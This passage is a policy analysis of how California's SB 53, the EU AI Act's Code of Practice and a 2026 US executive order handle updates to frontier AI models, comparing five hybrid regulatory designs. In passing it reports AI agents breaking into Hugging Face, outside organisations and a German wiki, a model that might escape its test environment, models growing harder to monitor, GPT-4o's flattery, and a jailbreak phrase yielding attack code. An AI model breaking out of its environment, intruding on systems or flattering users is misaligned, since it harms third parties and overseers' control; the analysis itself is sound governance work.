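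Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. A developer that wanted to release GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards could have amended its framework first and explained why.

Other pressures favour precision. Business customers and investors may trust a company more if it makes clear commitments, and journalists and rivals can compare published frameworks. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two passages that needed clarifying, and the company revised both in April. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has published five versions of it since February, so readers have to check which commitments applied on the day of a given model update.

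The best argument for letting developers write their own rules is that they know the most about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the policymaker's problem as a dilemma about evidence. A government that acts too early may lock in policies that don't work, and one that waits leaves the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose evidence that the state can check. California can later use that evidence to write better law.

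*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, reaches a similar conclusion about where to start. It argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The Codex case partly supports this. OpenAI had built the simulated networks that helped show the model's hacking ability, and it revised its tests as older ones stopped being informative. A state agency that wanted to write its own trigger would have had to build such tests or borrow OpenAI's. The dispute also took place in public, because OpenAI had published its framework and its results and the Midas Project could compare them.

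But the case also shows how much the approach depends on verification, which is where SB 53 is weaker. California dropped the audits, and it can't fine a company that faithfully follows a poor framework. Ziosi and colleagues say the state will need to get better at evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, stresses the need to make sure AI companies decide in the public interest.

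Few people can do this checking, and many of them work for the companies at some point. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, while another writer has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

Some of the weakness would be easy to fix. California could keep relying on developers' expertise but require each framework to contain a usable test for "substantially modified", with examples of updates that meet it and updates that don't. It could also make a weakened commitment take effect only once the company has published it. These changes would require a company to say, before it ships an update, which updates it thinks it has to report, without requiring the state to decide which hacking test is best.

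## What do the EU and the US government require before release?

California leaves each developer to define when a changed model needs a new report. The European Union publishes examples of changes that should reopen a model's safety assessment, although the developer still judges whether a given change is large enough. The US federal government published no such test in 2026. It restricted two of Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, and wrote a review framework that it has kept secret.

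### The binding Act and the voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties don't specify what counts as passing, so most of them are standards in Kaplow's sense.

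A Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or they can use other methods and persuade the Commission that those are adequate. The Code is not a complete safe harbour, since its safety and security chapter states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

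### Light tests and full assessments

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a developer runs light tests throughout a model's life, at "appropriate" trigger points that it chooses itself. It can base them on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing per answer, or affordances (what the model can act on, such as tools). The tests can be automated and needn't meet the Code's requirements for scientific rigour. The developer has to describe and justify its triggers in its safety framework, which goes unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* permits such tests but doesn't require them, which looks weaker than what the Code requires of its signatories.

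If the light tests raise concerns, the developer tests more thoroughly or moves to a full assessment. The full assessment has four steps. The developer first identifies the risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable under the criteria in its framework. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

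Every model needs a full assessment before its first release. The developer records the result in a Model Report, which explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 it must update the report, and repeat the assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

| Ground for updating the report | An update or event that might qualify |
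|---|---|
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer. | A programming model gains access to a web browser. |
| People use the model differently, or developers build it into other systems. | A company puts an old model into a much better harness. |
| The model, or a similar one, has a serious incident or a near miss. | A rival's comparable model escapes from its test environment. |
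| Better testing methods or other developments suggest that the assessment was wrong. | Researchers find that two settings nearly triple a model's score. |
| A condition occurs that the developer had said would undermine its justification. | The model passes a hacking score that the report gave as a limit. |

These examples cover nearly all the types of model changes that a training-compute trigger misses. Loosening a safeguard isn't on the list, but it would usually undermine the justification too, because developers often rely on safeguards to argue that a risk is acceptable. Signatories are also expected to interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, so a developer can't safely argue that an unlisted change doesn't count.

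Under two of the grounds, a developer may have to reassess a model it hasn't changed, either because a test has gone out of date or because a competitor has had an accident. The Code thus deals with stale rules by keeping the duty constant while the tests that satisfy it change.

A developer that deliberately makes a change requiring an update to the report must finish the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change. If the update is required for another reason, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem to finish them.

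"Materially" is no more precise than "significantly" in Anthropic's own policy. The Code's examples leave less room for dispute, but a developer that considers a change immaterial can still release it without a full assessment. The Code also covers mostly severe risks. Lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort made the product worse but not more dangerous, so it probably would not have triggered any requirement. GPT-4o's flattery is harder to classify. It doesn't fit the Code's description of harmful manipulation, which concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. But "public mental health" is one of the examples developers must consider when listing risks, so OpenAI might have had to assess it.

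### A report every six months

As a backstop to these judgments, the Code requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. A series of changes that are not material individually will therefore usually come up for review eventually. During negotiations over the Code, some in the industry objected that reporting every six months would take engineers away from safety work to write redundant documents.

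The final text has three exceptions. A developer can skip the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every identified risk.

Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for that comparison. The developer must not foresee any way for the model to cause harm that is materially different from those of the reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference, for instance in tools or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. A model that meets all three conditions also needs no outside evaluators.

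This test would be weaker on benchmarks where models already score near the maximum, but the Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin. A model can serve as a reference only if the developer has fully assessed it and reported the result to the AI Office, or if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. So a developer can't compare each version with the last and let small increases in risk add up, unless it fully assesses the versions along the way.

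### New tools for a released model

Suppose a developer sells a model that can only write text and now wants to let it browse the web and run commands on a computer. The Model Report says the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable, partly because the model can't act on a network by itself.

The developer's framework lists new tools as a trigger for light testing. The developer runs an automated set of hacking exercises, and the model's success rate rises from 20% without the tools to 45% with them. Part of the old justification is now false, and the Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require updating the report. The developer therefore has to update it, and because it is making the change on purpose, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the tools.

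The developer may reuse earlier results that still apply, but it has to consider whether a browser also makes the model better at, say, finding information about weapons. The Code requires tests under conditions that match the expected use, including an equivalent harness and equivalent tools, so the developer can't test the model in a weaker set-up than the one it sells. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators normally have to take part as well. The developer can't avoid this by calling the new version similarly safe, because its hacking scores have risen and it could cause harm in new ways.

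Suppose the developer finds the risk unacceptable, adds a safeguard that makes the model ask the user before running any command on an outside computer, and tests again. If the risk is now acceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer can finish the report and release the tools.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve any of this. Under Measure 7.7, the developer must send it the updated report within five business days of confirming the report. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office might therefore see the full report about four weeks after users get the tools.

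If the new tool only lets the model read a calendar, the light tests would probably show no change, and the developer could release it immediately. The system depends on developers telling the two cases apart honestly. Testing a material change also takes four weeks, which is manageable for a major new ability. But a product that changes as often as Claude Code did would have two more changes ready by then, so its developer would have to group material changes.

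### When does a changed model become a new one?

In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) says that a model's life begins with its first large training run and includes everything its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. Fine-tuning by the original developer therefore never produces a new model, and the duty to assess risk continues. This makes it less useful for a developer trying to escape these duties to argue that an updated version is a separate model, or that an update is too small to create one.

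Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that this threshold applies only to downstream companies, not to the original developer. Like other compute triggers, it misses a powerful harness that a company builds around someone else's model. An original developer that knew about the harness would still have to consider it in its own assessment.

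Further training can also bring a model under the systemic risk duties. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts cumulative compute, so a developer that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and later added 3 × 10²⁴ would pass it. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, though it could argue that the model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes.

The broad definition may also help developers of older models. They have until August 2027 to comply for any model they released before August 2, 2025. If later training never creates a new model, an update to a model from 2024 would seem to share that extra time, even if the update made it much more capable. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, however, so developers have a good reason to follow them in the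 meantime. (The Act's exception for changes planned in advance concerns high-risk systems, and doesn't affect these duties.)

### What the AI Office has done since August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with €10bn in turnover, a 3% fine would be €300m. If a monitoring system cost €30m, a one in ten chance of that fine would justify buying it, but the same chance of California's maximum fine of $1m per violation would not.

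On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a recall is the harshest measure in the Act.

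In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. By late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

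The companies may have had no obligations under the EU's AI Act for what happened in testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports lawyers' view that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model that it never released. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its first large training run. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product it sells, so a model that writes most of a company's product code might qualify. No court has ruled on these questions.

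Another difficulty is that developers may not notice incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI filed after its agents took over the wiki, but that outside researchers had discovered the takeover. Signatories of the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, so the deadline doesn't help if they never find out.

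The AI Office has few people to check what developers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, or about one for each company that received an information request. Agence Europe had earlier reported 40 people working on AI safety, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter in November, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement by following the information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

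The reported questions concern incidents, security and monitoring, not whether a particular update needed a full assessment. So developers still don't know how strictly the AI Office will interpret "materially undermined".

### Washington steps in

The events behind the US policy began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that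 this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That release may come before the public launch. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

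The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. Just Security argues that it couldn't lawfully have done so, because a permit system would need a basis in an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to impose controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both models went offline. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

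The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with officials beforehand and been assured that it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no reported expert evaluation. It adds that the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls, since the White House had not previously treated them as a possible tool.

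On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but restricted the model at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

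The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but Cato, which favours small government, also calls the result a licensing system in disguise.

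### Does the federal review cover updates?

Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has to submit a changed version of a model the government has already seen. Both known interventions concerned new models, so neither shows what would happen if OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6 or gave it new tools.

The order's emphasis on cyber capability suggests which updates it might cover. If the threshold depends on how well a model hacks, further training or a better harness could bring an uncovered model under the order, but an update that only made the model more sycophantic would not. The government would need some way to learn of the change, which could be a duty to notify, a list of material changes like the Code's, or an informal telephone call. A company considering whether to take part would want to know which of these applied.

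A 30-day review of every update would soon become unworkable. A product with 26 updates a year would have about two under review at any time. Five such products would have about eleven, and each new update might depend on one the government was still reviewing. So the framework probably leaves out small changes, either through a written test or because officials choose not to ask to review them. Without a written test, a developer can't know which changes count as small until someone objects.

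### Comparing the two

European developers can better predict what an update will require. The Code lists new tools as an example of a material change, so a company that plans to add a browser can start testing a month before launch, though it may still misjudge a borderline case. American developers can't look up the threshold. The NSA may have fixed it in advance as an exact number, which would make it a rule by Kaplow's definition. But rules are easier to follow only if people can find out what they are, so a secret rule leaves developers guessing, much as a vague standard does. Without published decisions, they can't learn from precedent either. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise describes major uncertainty created by case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

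The US government acted faster than the EU. It imposed the export controls before its own framework existed, and it cleared GPT-5.6 in less time than the Code suggests for a single evaluation. The EU took more than a year to go from a finished Code to enforcement, and it was still collecting answers months after the Hugging Face break-in. For ordinary updates, however, the EU has the advantage, because a European developer that has done its tests can release without waiting for anyone. In the US, 30 days of government access could delay a launch even if the model proves harmless.

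The EU and the US government both keep most of the evidence private. In the EU, developers send the AI Office their Model Reports, redacted only where national security law requires it, but the public gets at most a summary. The EU has, however, published the test that developers must meet. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission must also state its legal basis and purpose when it demands information. The US government has published neither its test nor its reasons for restricting Fable.

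Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. The administration restricted Anthropic's models by legal order and OpenAI's by request. There may have been a good technical reason, such as a difference in the models' capabilities. But the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to label it a supply-chain risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether this influenced the decision. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor his family had invested in. It also imagines only one political party getting early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" before an election.

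The Code's text is the same for every signatory, but developers choose their own triggers for light tests and their own criteria for acceptable risk. If two companies made the same update, only one of them might run a full assessment. The AI Office can at least compare their frameworks and ask them to explain the difference.

### When the risk is new

A published list of triggers reflects the dangers its drafters knew about. When a model unexpectedly shows a new ability to break into computers, there may be no agreed test for it and no time to consult on one. The government may also know things it can't publish, such as which systems are vulnerable, and attackers could learn from a public threshold for hacking what defenders can't stop. Shavell's model allows for this situation, in which the regulator has information that firms lack.

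The possible harm can also justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose that keeping Mythos and Fable offline cost Anthropic and its users $20m a day, or $380m over 19 days, and that the models could have caused $50bn of damage. The restriction was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that damage by at least 0.76 percentage points. Officials could reasonably have believed that it did without being able to prove it. These figures are invented, and outsiders cannot replace them with better ones because the government has not published its evidence.

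Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The EU's power to restrict or recall a model is also discretionary, but it comes from a published law, and developers can challenge its use in court.

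The argument for discretion weakens each time the same risk recurs. In June the government had no finished test for hacking ability, so improvising may have been its best option. It has had a test since August, and it could tell developers which kinds of update require a new review without revealing the test's questions or pass mark.

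## How can rules and standards be combined?

A government could use a rule to select which model updates to review and a standard to assess them. It could publish a list of the kinds of updates it wants to review, then let officials judge each one on its merits. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* finds that safety regimes often contain several types of regulation. It also warns that arguments for one type over another too often rest on anecdote, because systematic research is lacking.

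People have proposed or tried at least five ways of mixing the two that could apply to model updates.

### Start with principles and add rules

Schuett and colleagues prefer to start with principles under close oversight, but they would allow a few rules from the beginning and add more as people learn what works. For each requirement, they ask how specific it should be at most and who should specify it.

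A legislature, an agency and a standards body could divide the work of governing updates. The statute might require only that developers assess any update that could materially raise a severe risk. The agency's regulations could list the kinds of update that require notice and the records developers must keep. A voluntary technical standard, which is the easiest of the three to change, could describe how to run a hacking test.

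The best argument for this order is that early rules are likely to be wrong. In the earlier invented example, a rule that got 11% of updates wrong saved nothing compared with a standard. If two years of supervised practice cut the error rate to 6%, the savings would cover the rule's extra drafting cost after 72 updates. Waiting those two years would not forfeit any savings, because the early rule would not have produced any.

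The main weakness is that somebody has to apply the principles until rules replace them. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators start with limited expertise and information, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. Without that capacity, the principles may do as little as Britain's did at Northern Rock. The design also doesn't require the later move to rules. A statute could help by requiring the agency to state, after every 40 updates it reviews, which of its judgments it is ready to write as rules.

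### Require a plan instead of a result

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast it with laws that prescribe either a technology or a result. California's SB 53 and the UN's rules on car software are both largely management-based.

One of their examples is the system that US meat and poultry plants have had to use since the late 1990s. A plant traces the food through each stage of processing, lists what could contaminate it, and identifies the "critical control points" where staff can remove or reduce the danger. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do if a check fails.

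A developer that lets an AI assistant make payments could set a control point just before money leaves the account. The assistant might need the user's confirmation to spend more than $100. Staff would check the logs every day and switch payments off if the assistant had exceeded the limit without confirmation. The regulator wouldn't choose the limit, but it could ask for the developer's reasoning and the logs.

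Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ too much for the government to prescribe one method and where it can't easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for frontier updates, because developers keep changing their methods and a regulator can't use the number of catastrophes to judge whether a precaution against them works.

The firm also needs a reason to plan honestly. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1m to it, so it will plan if planning costs less than $100,000. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a fix that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2m on it. The expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm will not plan. A developer that must repair every danger it finds has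 the same reason to test less. The law therefore has to penalise poor planning as well as failure to carry out the plan.

A Massachusetts law required plants to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. A duty only to plan would probably achieve less in AI, because using fewer chemicals can save money, while a safeguard that makes a model refuse more requests may drive away customers.

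Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the approach on a larger scale. Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under the laws with the rest. Plants under the laws had larger falls in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

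This is much better evidence than a handful of case studies, but the figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main tool of environmental protection. AI regulators would also lack a measure as simple as pounds of chemicals released.

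The main weakness is enforcement. The FDA, which used a similar system for fish, could visit each processor only once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line that inspectors had chosen wasn't running. Three years after the requirement began, most processors' plans still didn't comply. Meat inspectors were in the plants continuously and could judge whether staff followed the plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it might take up to five more years to review every plan, and a frontier developer would rewrite its plan several times in that period.

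### Offer a safe harbour, with negligence behind it

Under a safe harbour, an agency publishes an update protocol that developers may choose to follow. If a developer follows it and the update still causes harm, courts treat the developer as having taken reasonable care. A developer can use its own methods instead, but then has to defend them under ordinary negligence law.

In the earlier example of vague courts, the best level of care cost $20m, but a developer spent $25m if the court was fairly predictable and $10m if it wasn't. Suppose that spending $20m on the agency's protocol now guarantees protection from damages. The developer will choose the protocol in either case, because every other option costs at least $24m, including expected damages. The same safe harbour can thus correct both too much care and too little.

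It can do this only if the agency sets the protocol at the right level. If $10m bought the same protection, both developers would spend $10m, and the total cost to society would be $45m instead of $40m. Even under the right protocol, victims bear $20m of expected harm and can't recover it from a developer that has done what the agency asked.

The main weakness of a complete safe harbour, which shields developers from liability if they follow a testing protocol, is that it gives them little reason to act on what they alone know. Suppose a developer's engineers see a 1% chance that a fault outside the protocol will cause $300m in harm, and a $1m test would prevent it. Under negligence law, the developer would run the test to avoid $3m in expected damages, but under a complete safe harbour it would skip the test and save $1m. If the protocol had consisted of the automated tests that OpenAI ran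 before the GPT-4o update, the safe harbour would have protected the company even though it ignored its uneasy testers.

Lawmakers could withdraw the protection from any developer that knew of a serious risk and ignored it. This would reintroduce a standard, because a court would have to decide what the developer knew and how serious the risk looked at the time. Developers might also avoid asking questions whose answers could make them lose the protection, so the protocol should require them to record and investigate staff concerns.

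The FDA's guidance for fish processors works somewhat like a safe harbour, though it doesn't protect them from lawsuits. A processor that follows the guidance will probably have an acceptable plan, and one that uses other methods must prove scientifically that those methods are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding. If that happened with AI, developers might keep running the agency's old test after inventing a better one.

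### Make every new model wait

Each of the designs so far could be limited to public releases. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that waiting until release is too late, because a company's internal use of a model can pose unacceptable risks, and thieves can steal a model even if nobody is using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, opposes delaying public releases unless developers also delay development and internal use.

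*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, proposed a simple rule for internal use. During training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Under the rule, the developer would send an auditor a hash of a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults of more capable models appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

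The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. Harmless models below a minimum level would be exempt. Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang argues that otherwise they would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would accumulate unused.

In an emergency, the auditor could allow one named checkpoint to be released early, but only to respond to a particular incident. For example, a repaired model might be able to counter one that is already doing damage. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission within a set number of days.

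The best argument for a fixed waiting period is that commercial pressure can't shorten it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 before its release in November 2025, and three working days to test Opus 4.6 the following February. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken significant time.

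Waiting periods also delay progress less than one might expect. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps with a company's own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modeled these waits with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock count this against the proposal, since Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but it is an advantage for a regulator that mainly wants time for tests.

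The ten-day waits can overlap, so a developer that files a checkpoint every week can still start using a new one every week, each ten days after filing. But a repair restarts the wait, because the retrained weights have a new hash. If testers find a fault on day 8 and the developer retrains the model that same day, the model reaches staff on day 18 at the earliest. Developers may therefore be tempted to leave small faults unfixed.

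The rule's main weakness is that the hash identifies only the weights. A new harness, tool or system prompt doesn't change the hash, so the rule would not have delayed any of the Claude Code changes in 2026. The rule also sets how long the tests last but not what results they should produce, and somebody still has to judge what "substantially more capable" means.

### Regulate the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover particular companies rather than particular models. A company might be covered once its annual spending on AI research or computing reached a certain amount. US law already regulates insurers and financial firms this way because their products change quickly.

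Much of the case rests on the faults of compute thresholds. In September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is getting harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether repeated work counts twice when engineers restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or whether a much cheaper model is covered if a covered model invented its design. Different states could give different answers for the same model.

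A company's annual spending is easier to establish, and it doesn't change when the company edits a prompt. There are perhaps five to ten frontier developers in the US, so a regulator could know each of them well. It could also examine matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

For updates, the design's main weakness is that it specifies which companies are covered but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on the requirements, which could range from light to strict and could include some for particular models. A covered company would still need to know whether it must test a new tool before adding it. The threshold can also miss a small firm that downloads a powerful open-weight model and spends $5m making it more dangerous. SB 53 partly regulates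 at the company level, since its main duties depend on revenue, but they apply only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold.

### Three updates under five designs

The differences are easier to see with particular updates. The examples here use invented details. The principles are at an early stage, and one regulator is watching. The required plan has a separate procedure for each kind of update. The safe harbour's protocol takes three days for a repair, ten for a new tool and thirty for major training. The waiting period is ten days and applies to both public release and internal use. Company regulation consists of quarterly reports and occasional inspections.

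Suppose first that criminals find a phrase that makes a public model write working attack code. The developer retrains the model overnight to refuse.

| Urgent security fix | Delay | Evidence | Who decides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principles first** | About a day | The developer's notice and a quick test | The developer, with the regulator watching | The fix breaks another safeguard that nobody checked. |
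| **Required plan** | About a day, if the plan covers emergencies | Records of each step | A manager named in the plan | Staff use the emergency procedure for ordinary changes. |
| **Safe harbour** | Three days, or none without the legal protection | Results of the agency's short test | The developer, then a court if someone sues | The developer waits for protection while attacks continue. |
| **Waiting period** | Ten days, or about one with the exception | Ten days of tests, or hardly any | The auditor, if the developer asks for the exception | The auditor hesitates, or lets a bad fix through. |
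| **Company regulation** | None | The next quarterly report | The developer | The regulator learns of a bad fix months later. |

If the attacks cost $2m a day, waiting ten days to release a fix costs $20m. A hasty fix might create a worse vulnerability and cause $500m of harm, so the wait is worthwhile only if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing that harm. The chance is probably lower for a small repair, so a waiting period without an emergency exception would do more harm than good in this case.

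Netflix engineers argue in QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026) that when a software company stops all releases after a failure, it also delays security patches, and the backlog of changes is then released all at once. But if an exception for urgent updates is too broad, a developer could call any profitable update urgent. Limiting the exception to one checkpoint and one incident, as annawang does, makes that harder.

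Now suppose a developer lets an office assistant that could only read email and invoices send messages and pay bills. The weights don't change.

| Wider tool access | Delay | Evidence | Who decides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principles first** | Perhaps two weeks | Tests that the developer thinks suitable | The developer, unless the regulator objects | The two disagree about what was adequate, but only after launch. |
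| **Required plan** | Two weeks | An analysis of what could go wrong at each step | The developer | The analysis leaves out dangers that are expensive to fix. |
| **Safe harbour** | Ten days | Results of the agency's tests | The developer, then a court if someone sues | Criminals use a trick that the protocol doesn't test. |
| **Waiting period** | None | None | The developer | The change escapes review because the hash is the same. |
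| **Company regulation** | None | Inspectors' findings on the company's general controls | The developer | Inspectors approve the general controls and never look at this tool. |

The required plan works best here because the main dangers depend on how this assistant handles money, which the developer understands better than an agency does. The developer can also limit the harm from a mistake by starting with 1% of customers and switching payments off within minutes.

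Finally, suppose a developer spends three months on reinforcement learning and produces a model that is much better at long research tasks. The developer plans to let its staff use the model before the public does.

| Large new post-training run | Delay | Evidence | Who decides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principles first** | A month or more | Tests, and answers to the regulator's questions | The developer, under close oversight | Everyone misjudges an ability that they have never seen before. |
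| **Required plan** | Six weeks | A new hazard analysis and test results | Senior managers | Managers choose the safeguards that cost least. |
| **Safe harbour** | Thirty days | Results of the agency's full set of tests | The developer, then a court if someone sues | The model passes old tests that don't cover its new ability. |
| **Waiting period** | Ten days before staff can use it | Tests of the exact weights | The law sets the date, and the developer judges the results | Ten days is too short to find a fault that appears only in long tasks. |
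| **Company regulation** | None | A quarterly report, and perhaps an inspection | The developer | Staff use the model for months before an inspector asks about it. |

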